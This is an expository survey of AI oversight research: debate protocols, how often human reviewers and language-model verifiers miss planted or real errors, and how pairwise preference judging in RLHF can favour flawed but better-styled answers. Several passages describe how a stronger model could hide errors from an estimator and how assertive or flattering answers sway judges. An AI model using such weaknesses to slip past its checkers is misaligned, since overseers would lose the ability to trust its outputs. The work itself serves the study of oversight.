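4. A program draws a set of truth values from those probabilities and works out the answer they imply. If the new probabilities differ on average from the earlier estimate in the direction that the prover named, the prover gains at the estimator's expense. If they differ in the other direction, the prover loses.
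5. The prover picks one subclaim to contest, and the debate repeats steps 2 to 4 for that subclaim.
6. After a fixed number of splits, a human judges the last subclaim, and the program scores the estimator's probability against this verdict.

The stakes rise by a factor of ρ (rho) each round. With ρ = 4 and three splits, the initial reward is worth 1/256 and the later rounds 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1. An estimator that gives false probabilities will eventually have to contradict either itself or the human judge. Because the stakes rise, an honest prover then gains more than it lost earlier.

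When the dishonest prover splits its claim into ten intervals, the estimator can assign each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and still be certain that the overall claim is false. These probabilities are consistent if exactly one interval contains a factor and each is equally likely to be the one. To gain much, the prover must pick a subclaim on which the estimator is badly wrong. But if neither side can locate the error, whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 0.1, or by 0.01 after another split into ten, and the prover gains little.

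Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. Completeness means that a prover can secure a minimum average reward against any estimator if it knows the answers to all its subclaims and has a suitably stable way of splitting the question. In the example with three splits, the minimum is 1/256. Soundness means that for every prover there is an estimator that limits the prover's average reward to roughly this minimum multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly. Against that estimator, a prover that is right on 80% of questions earns at most about 0.8/256 on average. Soundness holds even if the prover splits questions in an unstable way or obfuscates.

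These guarantees concern what is rewarded on average over many questions and don't certify any particular answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that the judge may not always be able to tell which side is correct. They also describe the estimator's computing needs as comparable to the prover's, but the bound includes a factor of 2^(3*m*), where *m* is the number of subclaims per split. For ten subclaims this factor is about a billion, so *m* has to be small.

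The proof also doesn't provide a way to train the estimator. It shows only that a good estimator exists, by constructing one through a procedure that nobody can run because every step needs the true answers. The theory assumes that the two models have similar abilities. In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving, Irving acknowledged that a much stronger prover could hide errors that it has detected and the estimator hasn't.

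So far there is little evidence from practice. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter language model to play prover and estimator on questions about long reading passages. The models settled into uninformative strategies instead of truthful reasoning. This is weak evidence against the protocol, since the models were very small and the estimator learned to match labels from larger models, not to win the game. A different form of debate did better on mathematics tasks in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*.

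### Arguments that depend on every step

A condition called stability limits completeness. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim's probability by at most ε from its true value can change the argument's conclusion with a probability of at most ρ × ε. An earlier version of the paper defined stability through conditional probabilities (the probability of one subclaim given that others are true), and its main theorem contained an error. The July 2026 version fixes the theorem by using each subclaim's overall probability instead.

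Suppose a model claims that a drug works because most of 99 studies support it, and 66 of them do. At least 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. Flipping the conclusion every time therefore means giving the supporting studies an average probability of being wrong of at least 17/66, or about 26%, so ρ is about 4. If the argument instead needs all 66 studies to be right, one wrong study is enough to flip the conclusion. Choosing that study at random changes each study's probability of being wrong by only 1/66, and the conclusion still flips every time, so ρ is 66.

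This is a problem for an honest prover. Suppose its answer is correct and rests on ten true subclaims, all of which must hold. A dishonest estimator can claim that exactly one is false and give each a 90% chance of being true, the same probabilities an honest estimator gave for the ten intervals. The honest prover knows the estimator is wrong, but each estimate is off by only 0.1, so the prover gains little by contesting any of them. The protocol can't tell a correct argument that depends on every step from an obfuscated one, and it errs on the side of rejecting both.

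Mathematical proofs have this form, and so does the claim that a program has no bugs in any of its hundred parts. Repeatedly splitting a proof in half doesn't help. Each split has a ρ of only 2, but a proof with a million steps needs 20 splits, and 2^20 is about a million. The reward for being right becomes so small that a developer would have to run about as many debates as the proof has steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could hand mathematical subclaims to a proof-checking program and keep debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. Barnes commented that the 2025 version didn't solve the examples in her original post.

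The limit is easier to see in a newer protocol, from Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. The prover splits its claim into subclaims and states which are true. The opponent can object that the conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, and the prover then loses at once. Otherwise the opponent picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities it calculates from the structure of the argument, so it doesn't need to know which subclaim is false. If the claim about the 99 studies is wrong, at least 17 of the 66 supporting studies must be wrong, so a random pick has about a one in four chance of picking a wrong one.

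With three such splits, one debate catches a wrong answer at least 1 time in 64, and about 190 debates catch it with 95% probability. Checking everything would mean judging 99^3, or nearly a million, subclaims. This guarantee applies to each individual question, unlike the soundness guarantee in prover-estimator debate. But if the prover says that only 50 of the 99 studies support the drug, a single bad study would overturn the majority. The opponent would have to check all 50, so the prover loses for making an argument too sensitive to a single error, even if the argument is correct.

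Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if asking a human is the only way to find out whether a basic step is right. An argument with a million separate steps that must all be right needs on the order of a million checks. Barnes and Christiano had similarly concluded from their experiments that people can trust an argument only if checking it at random would probably expose a flaw, either because the argument is short or because it would take many flaws to invalidate it.

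An opponent that understands the subject may avoid this limit, since a good mathematician can often tell which lemma looks wrong without checking every line. Barnes hopes for a protocol that can distinguish debaters who would have recognized an error from those who wouldn't, but nobody has found one.

Christiano's claim that a reported flaw is easy to confirm therefore holds only when somebody can say where the flaw is. If the opponent can say only that one of a thousand steps is wrong, the judge doesn't know which step to examine, so checking the allegation takes as much work as certifying the argument.

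## How often do people and models miss errors?

When nobody has pointed to a suspect step, a judge has to search the whole answer. Researchers can measure how well judges do this by giving them work with errors that the researchers planted or paid experts to find. Journal peer review provides good evidence about people, and mathematical proofs provide good evidence about language models.

### Errors planted in medical papers

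Medical researchers have directly tested how many errors reviewers catch, which the agreement between NeurIPS committees that Leike cited doesn't measure. In a 1998 trial, Godlee and colleagues took a paper that a medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses, and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who returned a report commented on an average of two of the eight. Hiding the authors' names from reviewers, or asking reviewers to sign their reports, made no significant difference.

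Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a similar trial with 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal. Every reviewer received the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors inserted into its methods. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training some of the reviewers after the first paper helped only slightly. A Cochrane review of ten studies similarly concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

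These counts probably understate how well reviewers can refute a bad paper. Greenhalgh unknowingly reviewed a paper with eight inserted errors for a BMJ experiment. In a letter to Times Higher Education, she said she had told the editors that the paper would probably never be publishable, listed three fatal flaws, and offered to look more closely if they wanted a fuller list. She scored at most three out of eight for errors found, but the editors had all they needed to reject the paper. Richard Smith, a former editor of the BMJ, replied that most reviewers still miss most errors, including some egregious ones. Both may be right, since a reviewer who has found one fatal flaw has little reason to keep looking.

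The low counts are more worrying for a paper with only one serious flaw. If reviewers search for one flaw about as well as Schroter's reviewers searched for nine, each has roughly a 30% chance of noticing it, and two independent reviewers would both miss it about half the time. Schroter's reviewers most often caught biased randomization, a faulty way of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who rejected the papers identified it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't.

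### Hard2Verify

For language models, the most detailed evidence comes from Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*. They had three of the strongest models of the time (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) write step-by-step solutions to 80 recent problems from mathematics competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad. Most of the problems asked for a proof or some other open-ended answer, so a verifier couldn't just compare the final result with an answer key.

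The researchers kept 200 solutions, with 1,860 steps in total, and 52 annotators graded every step. Most annotators had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. They could consult the official solutions and use software, but grading one solution still took them 90 minutes on average, and each review of the grades took another 63. A step counted as correct only if it was valid, properly justified and did not depend on an earlier mistake. The annotators marked 1,080 steps correct, or 58%, and 780 wrong.

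Pandit and colleagues then asked 29 verifiers to grade the same steps. The table below shows six of them and a hypothetical verifier that accepts everything. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Verifier | Correct steps accepted (1 − *f*) | Wrong steps rejected (*d*) | *d* − *f* | Share of accepted steps that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% | 0.73 | 86% |
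| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% | 0.67 | 85% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 95% | 62% | 0.56 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 44% | 0.41 | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% | 0.12 | 61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 10% | 0.09 | 60% |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 0 | 58% |

The weaker verifiers fail mainly by accepting almost everything. Llama 3.3 70B rarely rejected a correct step and accepted a larger share of them than any of the other 28 verifiers, but it also accepted 90% of the wrong steps. Its approval therefore provides almost no information, raising the probability that a step is correct only from 58% to 60%.

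An acceptance multiplies the odds that a step is correct by (1 − *f*)/(1 − *d*), which is about 4.4 for GPT-5 and about 1.1 for Llama. The numerator can never exceed 1, and it was already above 0.85 for almost every general-purpose model in the test. Nearly all the difference between a useful verifier and a useless one therefore comes from the denominator, the share of wrong steps that get through, so a verifier can certify a step only if it would have objected to an error.

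Verifiers can do poorly for reasons other than leniency. The test included process reward models, which developers train to score individual steps. One of these, Skywork-PRM-7B, accepted 75% of the wrong steps but only 52% of the correct ones, so its verdicts would have been more useful reversed.

### What the verifiers overlooked

Pandit and colleagues looked at some errors that Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model, had missed. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved a claim for a single input and then used it as if it held for all inputs. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 divided a problem into cases and left one out. Like the median function's failure on lists of even length, both mistakes lie in cases that the solution doesn't address, so a verifier that checks only the written steps can easily overlook them.

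Rejecting a flawed proof is also easier than finding its flaw. If marking any step wrong counts as rejecting the proof, GPT-5 rejected 148 of the 158 flawed proofs. But the published scores imply that it correctly identified the first wrong step in only 107 of them. In the other 41, it either marked a correct step wrong or noticed a problem only at a later step. It also rejected 6 of the 42 correct proofs, because wrongly marking a single step is enough to reject a whole proof.

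The step-level rates also need careful interpretation, because every step built on a mistake counts as wrong. The 158 flawed proofs contain 780 wrong steps, about five each, and many of these follow from an earlier error in the same proof. A verifier that misses the original error will tend to accept the steps that follow from it, so the 780 wrong steps amount to far fewer than 780 independent tests of whether a verifier can find a flaw.

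The catch rate also depended on which model wrote the proof. The three models that wrote solutions also served as verifiers, and all three caught Claude Sonnet 4's errors most often. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had their lowest catch rates on Gemini's errors. Models that write better proofs may make subtler errors, in which case a verifier's measured catch rate will fall as the models it checks improve.

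When gpt-oss-120B reasoned at its highest setting instead of its lowest, its score as a verifier rose from 61 to 75. The score is an average that penalizes weakness on either correct or wrong steps. Taking a majority vote over as many as 16 quick judgments from the smaller gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference. Repeated checks could still help, because a majority vote discards any objection that appears in only a few of the judgments. If each judgment has a 30% chance of catching a flaw, the majority will usually miss it.

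### Is checking easier than solving?

Pandit and colleagues also compared checking with solving by having GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each grade their own solutions. For each problem, the researchers recorded the share of steps that the model wrote correctly and the share that it graded correctly. The share graded correctly was higher, with only a few exceptions. This made the researchers optimistic that verifiers may not need to be as powerful as the models they check.

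The comparison between a model's grading and solving scores is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a model writes a ten-step solution and gets six steps right. If it then accepts all ten without reading them, it agrees with the experts on six, which matches its solving score of 60%. If it catches just one of the four wrong steps and raises no false alarms, its grading score rises to 70%, even though it still approves three errors.

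If a share *s* of the steps is correct, a verifier that rejects a share *f* of the correct steps and catches a share *d* of the errors grades *s*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *s*)*d* of all steps correctly. This exceeds *s* whenever (1 − *s*)*d* is greater than *s* × *f*. Llama 3.3 70B meets this condition on the full set of steps. Its grades match the experts' on about 61% of them, while the stronger models, GPT-5, Gemini and Claude, wrote 58% correctly. By this measure, checking is easier for Llama than solving was for the stronger models, although Llama misses nine errors in ten.

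Grading whole proofs has the opposite problem. Only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were entirely correct, so a verifier that rejected all 72 without reading them would be right 94% of the time, compared with Claude's 6% success rate at solving.

The catch and false rejection rates are better evidence. GPT-5 rejected 79% of the wrong steps and only 6% of the correct ones, whereas a verifier that gave every step the same verdict would reject both at the same rate. GPT-5 can clearly tell good steps from bad ones, but it may not be able to do so on problems it can't solve. Pandit and colleagues noticed that the verifiers' ranking roughly follows their ability to solve hard problems, and suggested that some ability to solve may be necessary for checking. Annotators spent an average of 90 minutes grading each solution, even with the official answer at hand, which also suggests that checking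 a proof takes substantial work. IMO contestants get the same average time to solve a problem, with four and a half hours for three.

### Solving a problem and still misjudging it

Even if checking an answer requires the ability to solve the problem, that ability may not be enough. In *S2J*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on questions from MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). Each model answered the questions and, separately, chose the better of two answers to the same question. The researchers measured how often a model picked the wrong answer to questions it had solved, and called this share the solve-to-judge gap.

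Averaged over the three sets, the gap ranged from 14% for the best model to 37% for the worst. A model choosing at random would be wrong 50% of the time, so the worst model's ability to solve the problems gave it only limited help in judging answers. One question gives the point (4, 7) on the graph of *y* = 3*f*(2*x*) + 1 and asks for a point that must lie on *y* = *f*(*x*). Substituting *x* = 4 gives 7 = 3*f*(8) + 1, so *f*(8) = 2 and the point is (8, 2). Qwen2.5-7B found this point when solving the problem itself. As a judge, it preferred an answer that gave (2, 2) and wrote that (8, 2) did not follow from the steps.

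Part of the gap may come from lucky guesses. GPQA questions offer four options, so guessing gets 25% right, and Qwen2.5-7B solved only 32%. It probably guessed many of those, which may explain why it misjudged 45% of them. Guessing helps much less on MATH, where a model has to produce the answer itself, but Qwen2.5-7B still misjudged 34% of the problems it had solved. The best judge misjudged only 5% on MATH, so the gap varies by model.

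Giving the judges the right answer raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy from 60% to 83%. The four 32-billion-parameter models trained specially for judging went from 67–82% to 93–97%. A judge that has the right answer can compare each candidate with it instead of relying on finding the mistake. This suggests making the judge solve the problem first. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to do this, rewarding both its solution and its verdict, and the gap fell from 37% to 21%. Rewarding only the verdict reduced it to 30%.

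### Verifiers in 2026

Newer models are better at checking competition proofs, but they still miss errors. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on olympiad-level proofs that human experts had graded, without showing the models an official solution. Balanced accuracy, the average of the catch rate and the share of correct proofs accepted, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A judge that accepts everything would score 50%. The lowest and highest scores correspond to *d* − *f* values of about 0.53 and 0.75.

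The smaller models again did worse than the larger ones, mostly because they accepted flawed proofs more often, by an average of 13 percentage points. The two groups' false rejection rates differed by only about one point. Naik and colleagues read the mistaken verdicts and found two patterns. Sometimes a model repeated the proof's faulty reasoning and approved it. At other times it identified a gap, supplied the missing argument itself, and gave the proof credit for it, as a generous human reader might well do.

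When a prompt demanded rigorous step-by-step grading, most of the models caught nearly every flawed proof but also rejected many correct ones. GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27 points. Naik and colleagues got better results by combining the verdicts from several prompts, which brought some of the small models up to the level of the large ones.

A judge can also be lenient when it is given the right answer. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) compared GPT-5.5 with a strict rule-based grading program on 997 responses to mathematics problems. GPT-5.5 accepted 127 responses that the program rejected, and rejected only one that the program accepted. The paper attributes part of this difference to GPT-5.5 giving credit for unfinished work. Some of the 127 disagreements were the program's mistakes, however. When the program rejected a response because it couldn't read the answer, the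 rejection was usually wrong, for example because the response had written the right value in a different algebraic form.

Research mathematics is harder to judge. In *LemmaBench* (2026), models tried to prove lemmas from recent research papers and other models judged the proofs. Human experts agreed that 67% to 83% of the accepted proofs were correct, so the judges had missed errors in the rest. These figures show how far a mathematician can trust an acceptance, but not what share of the incorrect proofs the judges caught, because the figures also depend on how many proofs were incorrect to begin with. When the judges had to approve every step separately, they tended to reject proofs over imprecisions that a human would find insignificant.

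*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) describes an attempt to build a benchmark from proof problems. The strongest models were too expensive to judge proofs at the scale needed, and the cheaper ones were either too inaccurate or biased in favor of certain models' proofs. So the researchers switched to problems whose final answers they could check.

Some groups still rely on human specialists. In the First Proof exercise, the mathematicians who had set the research questions graded the models' full proofs. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026), which analyzes the results, explains that surface checks fail on such proofs because every step after a false assertion can follow correctly from the one before.

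Another approach is to let the verifier leave a step undecided. The protocol in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) labels each step verified, flawed or open. The verifier may call a step flawed only if it can explicitly demonstrate the flaw, and a step that it can neither confirm nor refute stays open. With only a yes-or-no verdict, it would have to either approve such a step or reject it without having found anything wrong.

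MathArena, a platform for testing models on mathematics, has a test called BrokenArXiv. As *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) explains, the test asks models to prove statements known to be false, so any claimed proof must be wrong and nobody has to find the error. The judge only has to decide whether the response claims to have proved the statement, and three alternative judges each agreed with the original one on at least 96.9% of responses. This method doesn't work for true statements, because somebody still has to find the flaw in a faulty proof.

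## What does a choice between two answers say about correctness?

The proof checkers judged each step or proof, but a rater in RLHF usually just picks the better of two answers. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is often better than the other, perhaps because it is clearer or less wrong, without being correct in any absolute sense.

### How choices become scores

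Most reward models rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer gets a score *r*, and the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

This is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible, which means minimizing the average of −ln of the probability it gave to each choice. If many raters compare the same two answers and A wins a fraction *p* of the comparisons, the best-fitting score difference is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

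The predicted choice between two answers depends only on the difference between their scores. As Lambert explains, adding the same number to every score leaves all the predictions unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the added number can even vary by request, so the model would fit the data equally well if it added ten points to every answer to one question and none to the answers to another. Two correct median functions could therefore score −4 and −3 while two faulty functions for some other task score 6 and 7, so no particular score separates right answers from wrong ones. Nor is a score the probability that an answer is correct, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) advises developers who need that probability to add a separate calibration step. Chess ratings have the same limit, since they predict who will win a game, but an even match doesn't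 show that either player is good.

The choice also doesn't show why the rater made it. The data set records the same thing whether the rater picked an answer for its accuracy, tone or layout. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), the reward model therefore has to infer the reasons from patterns across many pairs, and if the preferred answers tend to be detailed or polite, it may reward those qualities even where they are irrelevant.

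### A judge who misses most flaws

A small model of the judge shows when this goes wrong. Let A be the clumsy but correct median function, and B the tidy, faulty one. The judge notices B's flaw with probability *v*, for visibility, and then always picks A. Otherwise both functions seem to work, and the judge decides on style, picking A with probability *s*. The probability that A wins is

*v* + (1 − *v*)*s*

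Suppose *v* is 0.2 and *s* is 0.3. Of 100 judges, 20 notice the flaw in B and pick A. Of the other 80, 24 prefer A's style and 56 pick B. The correct function, A, wins only 44 times, so the best-fitting scores rate B about 0.24 points higher, even though none of the judges who picked B had noticed its flaw.

Collecting more comparisons doesn't help. With 100 judges, A might still get most of the votes by luck, but with 10,000 its share will almost certainly be within about a point of 44%, and the reward model will more reliably score the faulty function higher.

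The correct answer breaks even when *v* + (1 − *v*)*s* equals one half. Solving for *v* gives

*v* = (0.5 − *s*)/(1 − *s*)

For *s* = 0.3, the break-even point is 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. This is close to the share of major errors that reviewers caught in the BMJ trial, so it is within the range that careful people achieve. If judges have no preference between the styles (*s* = 0.5), even a flaw that few of them notice gives the correct answer a majority. If everyone who misses the flaw prefers B (*s* = 0), half of the judges have to notice it for the two answers to tie, so a flaw that more than half notice always leaves the wrong answer in the minority.

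False alarms slightly raise the break-even visibility. Suppose the judge also mistakenly sees a flaw in A 5% of the time, independently, and chooses by style when it sees flaws in both answers or in neither. A then wins about 42% of the time, and the break-even visibility rises to about 0.32.

A real judge may notice a flaw and think it minor. Style can also be a useful clue, because someone who took care over the layout may have taken care over the logic too. If that makes *s* greater than 0.5, the correct answer wins most of the time, however hard the flaw is to see. Under this model, wrong answers can win most of the time only where they tend to look better than correct ones. Training a language model towards whatever scores well could make that more common.

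### When both answers are right, or both are wrong

Raters also compare pairs in which the two answers are equally correct or equally wrong. Leaving false alarms aside, the possibilities are these:

| The pair | What decides the choice | What the reward model can learn |
|---|---|---|
| One correct, one wrong, flaw seen | The flaw | That this flaw is bad |
| One correct, one wrong, flaw missed | Style | What judges like, even if the wrong answer has more of it |
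| Both correct | Style | What judges like |
| Both wrong, one flaw seen | The flaw that the judge saw | That this flaw is bad, and that an answer with a hidden flaw is better |
| Both wrong, both flaws seen | Which flaw seems worse | How serious judges think each flaw is |
| Both wrong, no flaw seen | Style | What judges like |

Suppose half of all answers are correct, developers pair answers at random, and the judge notices the flaw in 20% of the wrong ones. Each answer then has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that the judge notices. In 81 pairs out of 100, the judge notices no flaw and decides on style. In 18 pairs, the judge notices a flaw in exactly one answer, but in 8 of those the winning answer is also wrong. Only 10 pairs in 100 train the reward model to prefer a correct answer because of an error in the other one.

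If *s* is again 0.3 when a correct answer is paired with a wrong one, the chosen answer is correct in all 25 pairs where both answers are correct and in 22 of the 50 mixed pairs. The total is 47 correct choices out of 100, compared with 50 expected from a coin toss.

Comparing two wrong answers can still be useful. In *Varying Shades of Wrong*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model only on such comparisons. They used tasks where a program can measure how wrong an answer is. For example, if the shortest route through a network has length 5, an answer of 8 is less wrong than one of 11. After training, the model's wrong answers were less wrong on average, and up to 7% of its answers became correct. But when the untrained Llama model and GPT-3.5 compared two wrong answers directly, they picked the less wrong one about half the time, no better than guessing.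 Scoring the answers with a model and keeping only the pairs with large score gaps worked better.

Preferences can work this way because they teach the model a direction, and it may go further in that direction than any answer in the data. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) showed this with a trivial feature of style, the number of bold headings in an answer. The researchers trained a small Llama model to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two, using a method that learns from the pairs without a separate reward model. The average number of headings per answer rose from 5.9 to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading, though the training answers had only two or three. When the researchers instead trained the model to imitate the three-heading answers, the average fell from 5.9 to 4.4.

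The same effect can improve a model. Geng and colleagues also trained an eight-billion-parameter model to prefer the answers of a three-billion-parameter model to those of a model half that size. Although both sources were weak, the trained model matched a leading open model that had learned from much stronger ones. The three-billion-parameter model's answers differed from the smaller model's mostly by being better, but when judges see no flaw in either answer, they choose mainly by their taste in style.

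### What clinicians preferred

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 26,804 blind comparisons of 13 language models' answers to clinical questions, made by more than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries. The clinicians also rated answers from −2 to +2 on several qualities, including accuracy and harmlessness. A negative rating meant a clinically meaningful failure.

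For a subset of 5,168 comparisons, Elhassan and colleagues checked each clinician's choice against that clinician's ratings of both answers. Clinicians rated the answer they had chosen as less accurate than the other in 2.1% of cases, and as no more accurate in 39.0%. They rated it as less harmless in 4.0% and as no more harmless in 46.0%. The researchers conclude that preference is a poor proxy for clinical safety.

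Ties account for most of the 39%. In 36.9% of cases the clinician gave both answers the same accuracy rating, and in 2.1% the clinician chose the lower-rated answer. In the remaining 61.0%, the chosen answer had the higher rating. So when clinicians rated one answer as more accurate, they chose it about 97% of the time. Two good answers will often get the same mark on a five-point scale, and the clinician then has to choose for some other reason. Choices between tied answers don't show which answer is more accurate or that clinicians prefer worse medicine.

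A more serious limit is that the same clinician both rated the answers and chose between them. If a clinician overlooked a wrong dose, the error affected neither the ratings nor the choice. A clinician who missed every error could still always choose the answer they rated more accurate. The study therefore measures how far clinicians act on the errors they notice, not how many they miss. Different clinicians agreed less about accuracy than about qualities such as fairness or confidence, possibly because some noticed errors that others missed, or because they disagreed about the medicine.

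Elhassan and colleagues also tested which features best predict the choices. On a scale where 0 means no better than guessing, accuracy and harmlessness together scored 0.551, and a group of "surface" features scored 0.588. The difference is small, and "surface" is a misleading label for the group, which consists of length and the clinicians' own ratings of clarity and completeness. An incomplete answer that leaves out a warning sign of a stroke could kill someone, and an unclear instruction can harm a patient. The two groups also overlap heavily, since all the features together scored only 0.731. We therefore can't tell from these scores whether the choices were based on style or substance.

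### Choices that flip

A judge forced to choose between two answers can prefer one even when they are nearly equal. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compare the same two answers 50 times on each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from that judge's most common verdict on the task. The verdicts were almost always the same on about half of the tasks, but on 28% of the tasks more than a fifth of them differed from the most common one. When the judges scored the answers separately out of ten, the average gap between the two answers was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other.

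A good judge of two equally good answers would sometimes switch between them. If 50 verdicts split 25 to 25, the Bradley–Terry formula correctly gives both answers the same score. But when a data set holds only one verdict per pair, an arbitrary choice looks the same as a firm one. Asking judges how strongly they prefer an answer would help. Some early RLHF projects did this, but Lambert notes that developers still reduced the replies to a plain choice before training the reward model.

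A consistent bias, such as always preferring the tidier function, causes no flips but does more damage than flipping because it doesn't average out. The instability Yagubyan found may be smaller elsewhere, because the study used two older models from one company and deliberately paired answers of similar quality.

### Would ties help?

Suppose the judges of the two median functions can declare a tie, and do so whenever they notice no flaw. Of 100 judges, 20 now pick the correct function and 80 declare a tie. The correct function wins every decided comparison even though 80 judges still miss the flaw. The plain Bradley–Terry formula doesn't allow for ties, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out. But developers can leave ties out, or count each as half a win for both sides, which would give the correct function 60% of the wins.

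A tie option works only if judges use it. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave four open models pairs of answers that followed formatting instructions equally well, as a program had confirmed. The models were supposed to judge only how well the answers followed the instructions. They declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of pairs, and otherwise tended to pick the more assertive, wordy or flattering answer. When the same models rated each answer separately on a scale of 1 to 7, they gave both the same rating in 85% to 93% of cases.

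A judge may also call a tie because both answers seem fine or because both seem bad, and a reward model that learns only from differences between answers can't use that distinction.

### Rating each answer separately

Judges could also say whether each answer is correct, before or after choosing between them. When rating the functions separately, the judge who notices the flaw in the median function 20% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time accepts the correct function in 95% of cases and the faulty one in 80%. The correct function is accepted more often whenever *v* is greater than *f*, whereas a forced choice required a visibility of about 0.32. This assumes that style doesn't influence the ratings.

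Tripathi and colleagues tested that assumption on general questions. They rewrote the answer that a judge had rejected to sound more assertive, learned or flattering, without changing its factual content. The judges reversed their pairwise choices in about 35% of cases, but when they rated the answers separately, the order reversed in only about 9%. The lower figure may be partly because a judge who gives most answers the same rating will seldom reverse their order. But in a further test, the worse answer broke at least one of three formatting instructions. Making it more assertive sharply reduced the judges' accuracy in pairwise choices, especially when it broke only one or two instructions, and barely affected their separate ratings. This is good evidence for using separate ratings when the judge can check each requirement against the text.

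Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *JudgmentBench*, where 51 lawyers assessed answers to 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the answers at three intended levels of quality, following prompts that asked for more or less depth, precision, completeness and so on. For some tasks the lawyers compared answers in pairs, and for others they scored each answer on a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. Rankings from the comparisons had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, against 0.150 for the rubrics. A comparison also took less than half as long as rubric scoring.

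This doesn't show that the lawyers could detect errors, because nobody had planted any. The levels differed in general quality and length. Yang and colleagues later had lawyers judge pairs in which the weaker answer was longer, and estimated that about 66% of the better answers' advantage over chance was associated with their length. They caution that this may not be a bias, since good legal work may need more words.

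The lawyers' individual choices matched the intended order only 66.9% of the time. The near-perfect rankings came from pooling many choices, which turns a slight preference into a clear result. In the median function example, where the correct answer wins 44% of the time, pooling would favor the wrong answer just as clearly.

Developers can also train a reward model on correctness directly. Lambert describes outcome reward models, which learn from answers labeled correct or incorrect and estimate the probability that a new answer is correct. This score is meaningful on its own, but someone has to supply the labels, and an answer key covers only the final result. Elhassan and colleagues kept the clinicians' choices but reversed any vote for an answer that the same clinician had rated less accurate or more harmful. In the subset with full ratings, this can change at most about 6% of the votes,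 and it doesn't correct for errors the clinician missed.

### What a rubric adds

A rubric makes the judge look for particular things. If one criterion for the median function were "returns the mean of the two middle values for lists of even length", far more judges would notice the flaw. This helps only if someone foresaw the error. A rubric also leaves a record of the reasons. In *SoK*, a review of ways to grade legal answers, Nagl (2026) objects that a bare preference ranks an answer among others but gives no reasons and no grade that would still hold against a different set of answers.

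*CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) had a model compare two programs on one criterion at a time, with "tie" and "insufficient" evidence among the possible verdicts. With further refinements, this raised the model's agreement with human preferences from 60.4% to 66.3%. Existing methods that scored each program separately on generated criteria did worse than a single direct comparison. But agreement with human preferences doesn't establish correctness, because if the people missed a bug, a judge that missed it too could agree with them and be counted as accurate.

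When a grader adds up points, the points for what an answer gets right can also outweigh an error that invalidates it. Nagl describes a Polish experiment in which a language model graded three AI-written legal judgments, using the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis. It gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100, whereas the human examiners had given them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. Nagl recommends that examiners define in advance which errors should lead to a deduction or a lower grade, whatever else the answer gets right. Nobody has tested whether such a rule would have caught these three judgments, and the grader would still have had to notice the errors.

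## Can an evaluator reward correctness, or only penalize the errors it sees?

A grader can deduct points only for errors it notices, so a judge who cannot certify answers may seem unable to reward correctness. On this view, punishing visible errors teaches the model to avoid those errors, which is not the same as learning to be right. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) takes roughly this position on automatic checks. It treats a failed check as reliable evidence that an answer is wrong, but a passed check as showing only that the check found nothing. Popper took a similar view of theories that had survived their tests.

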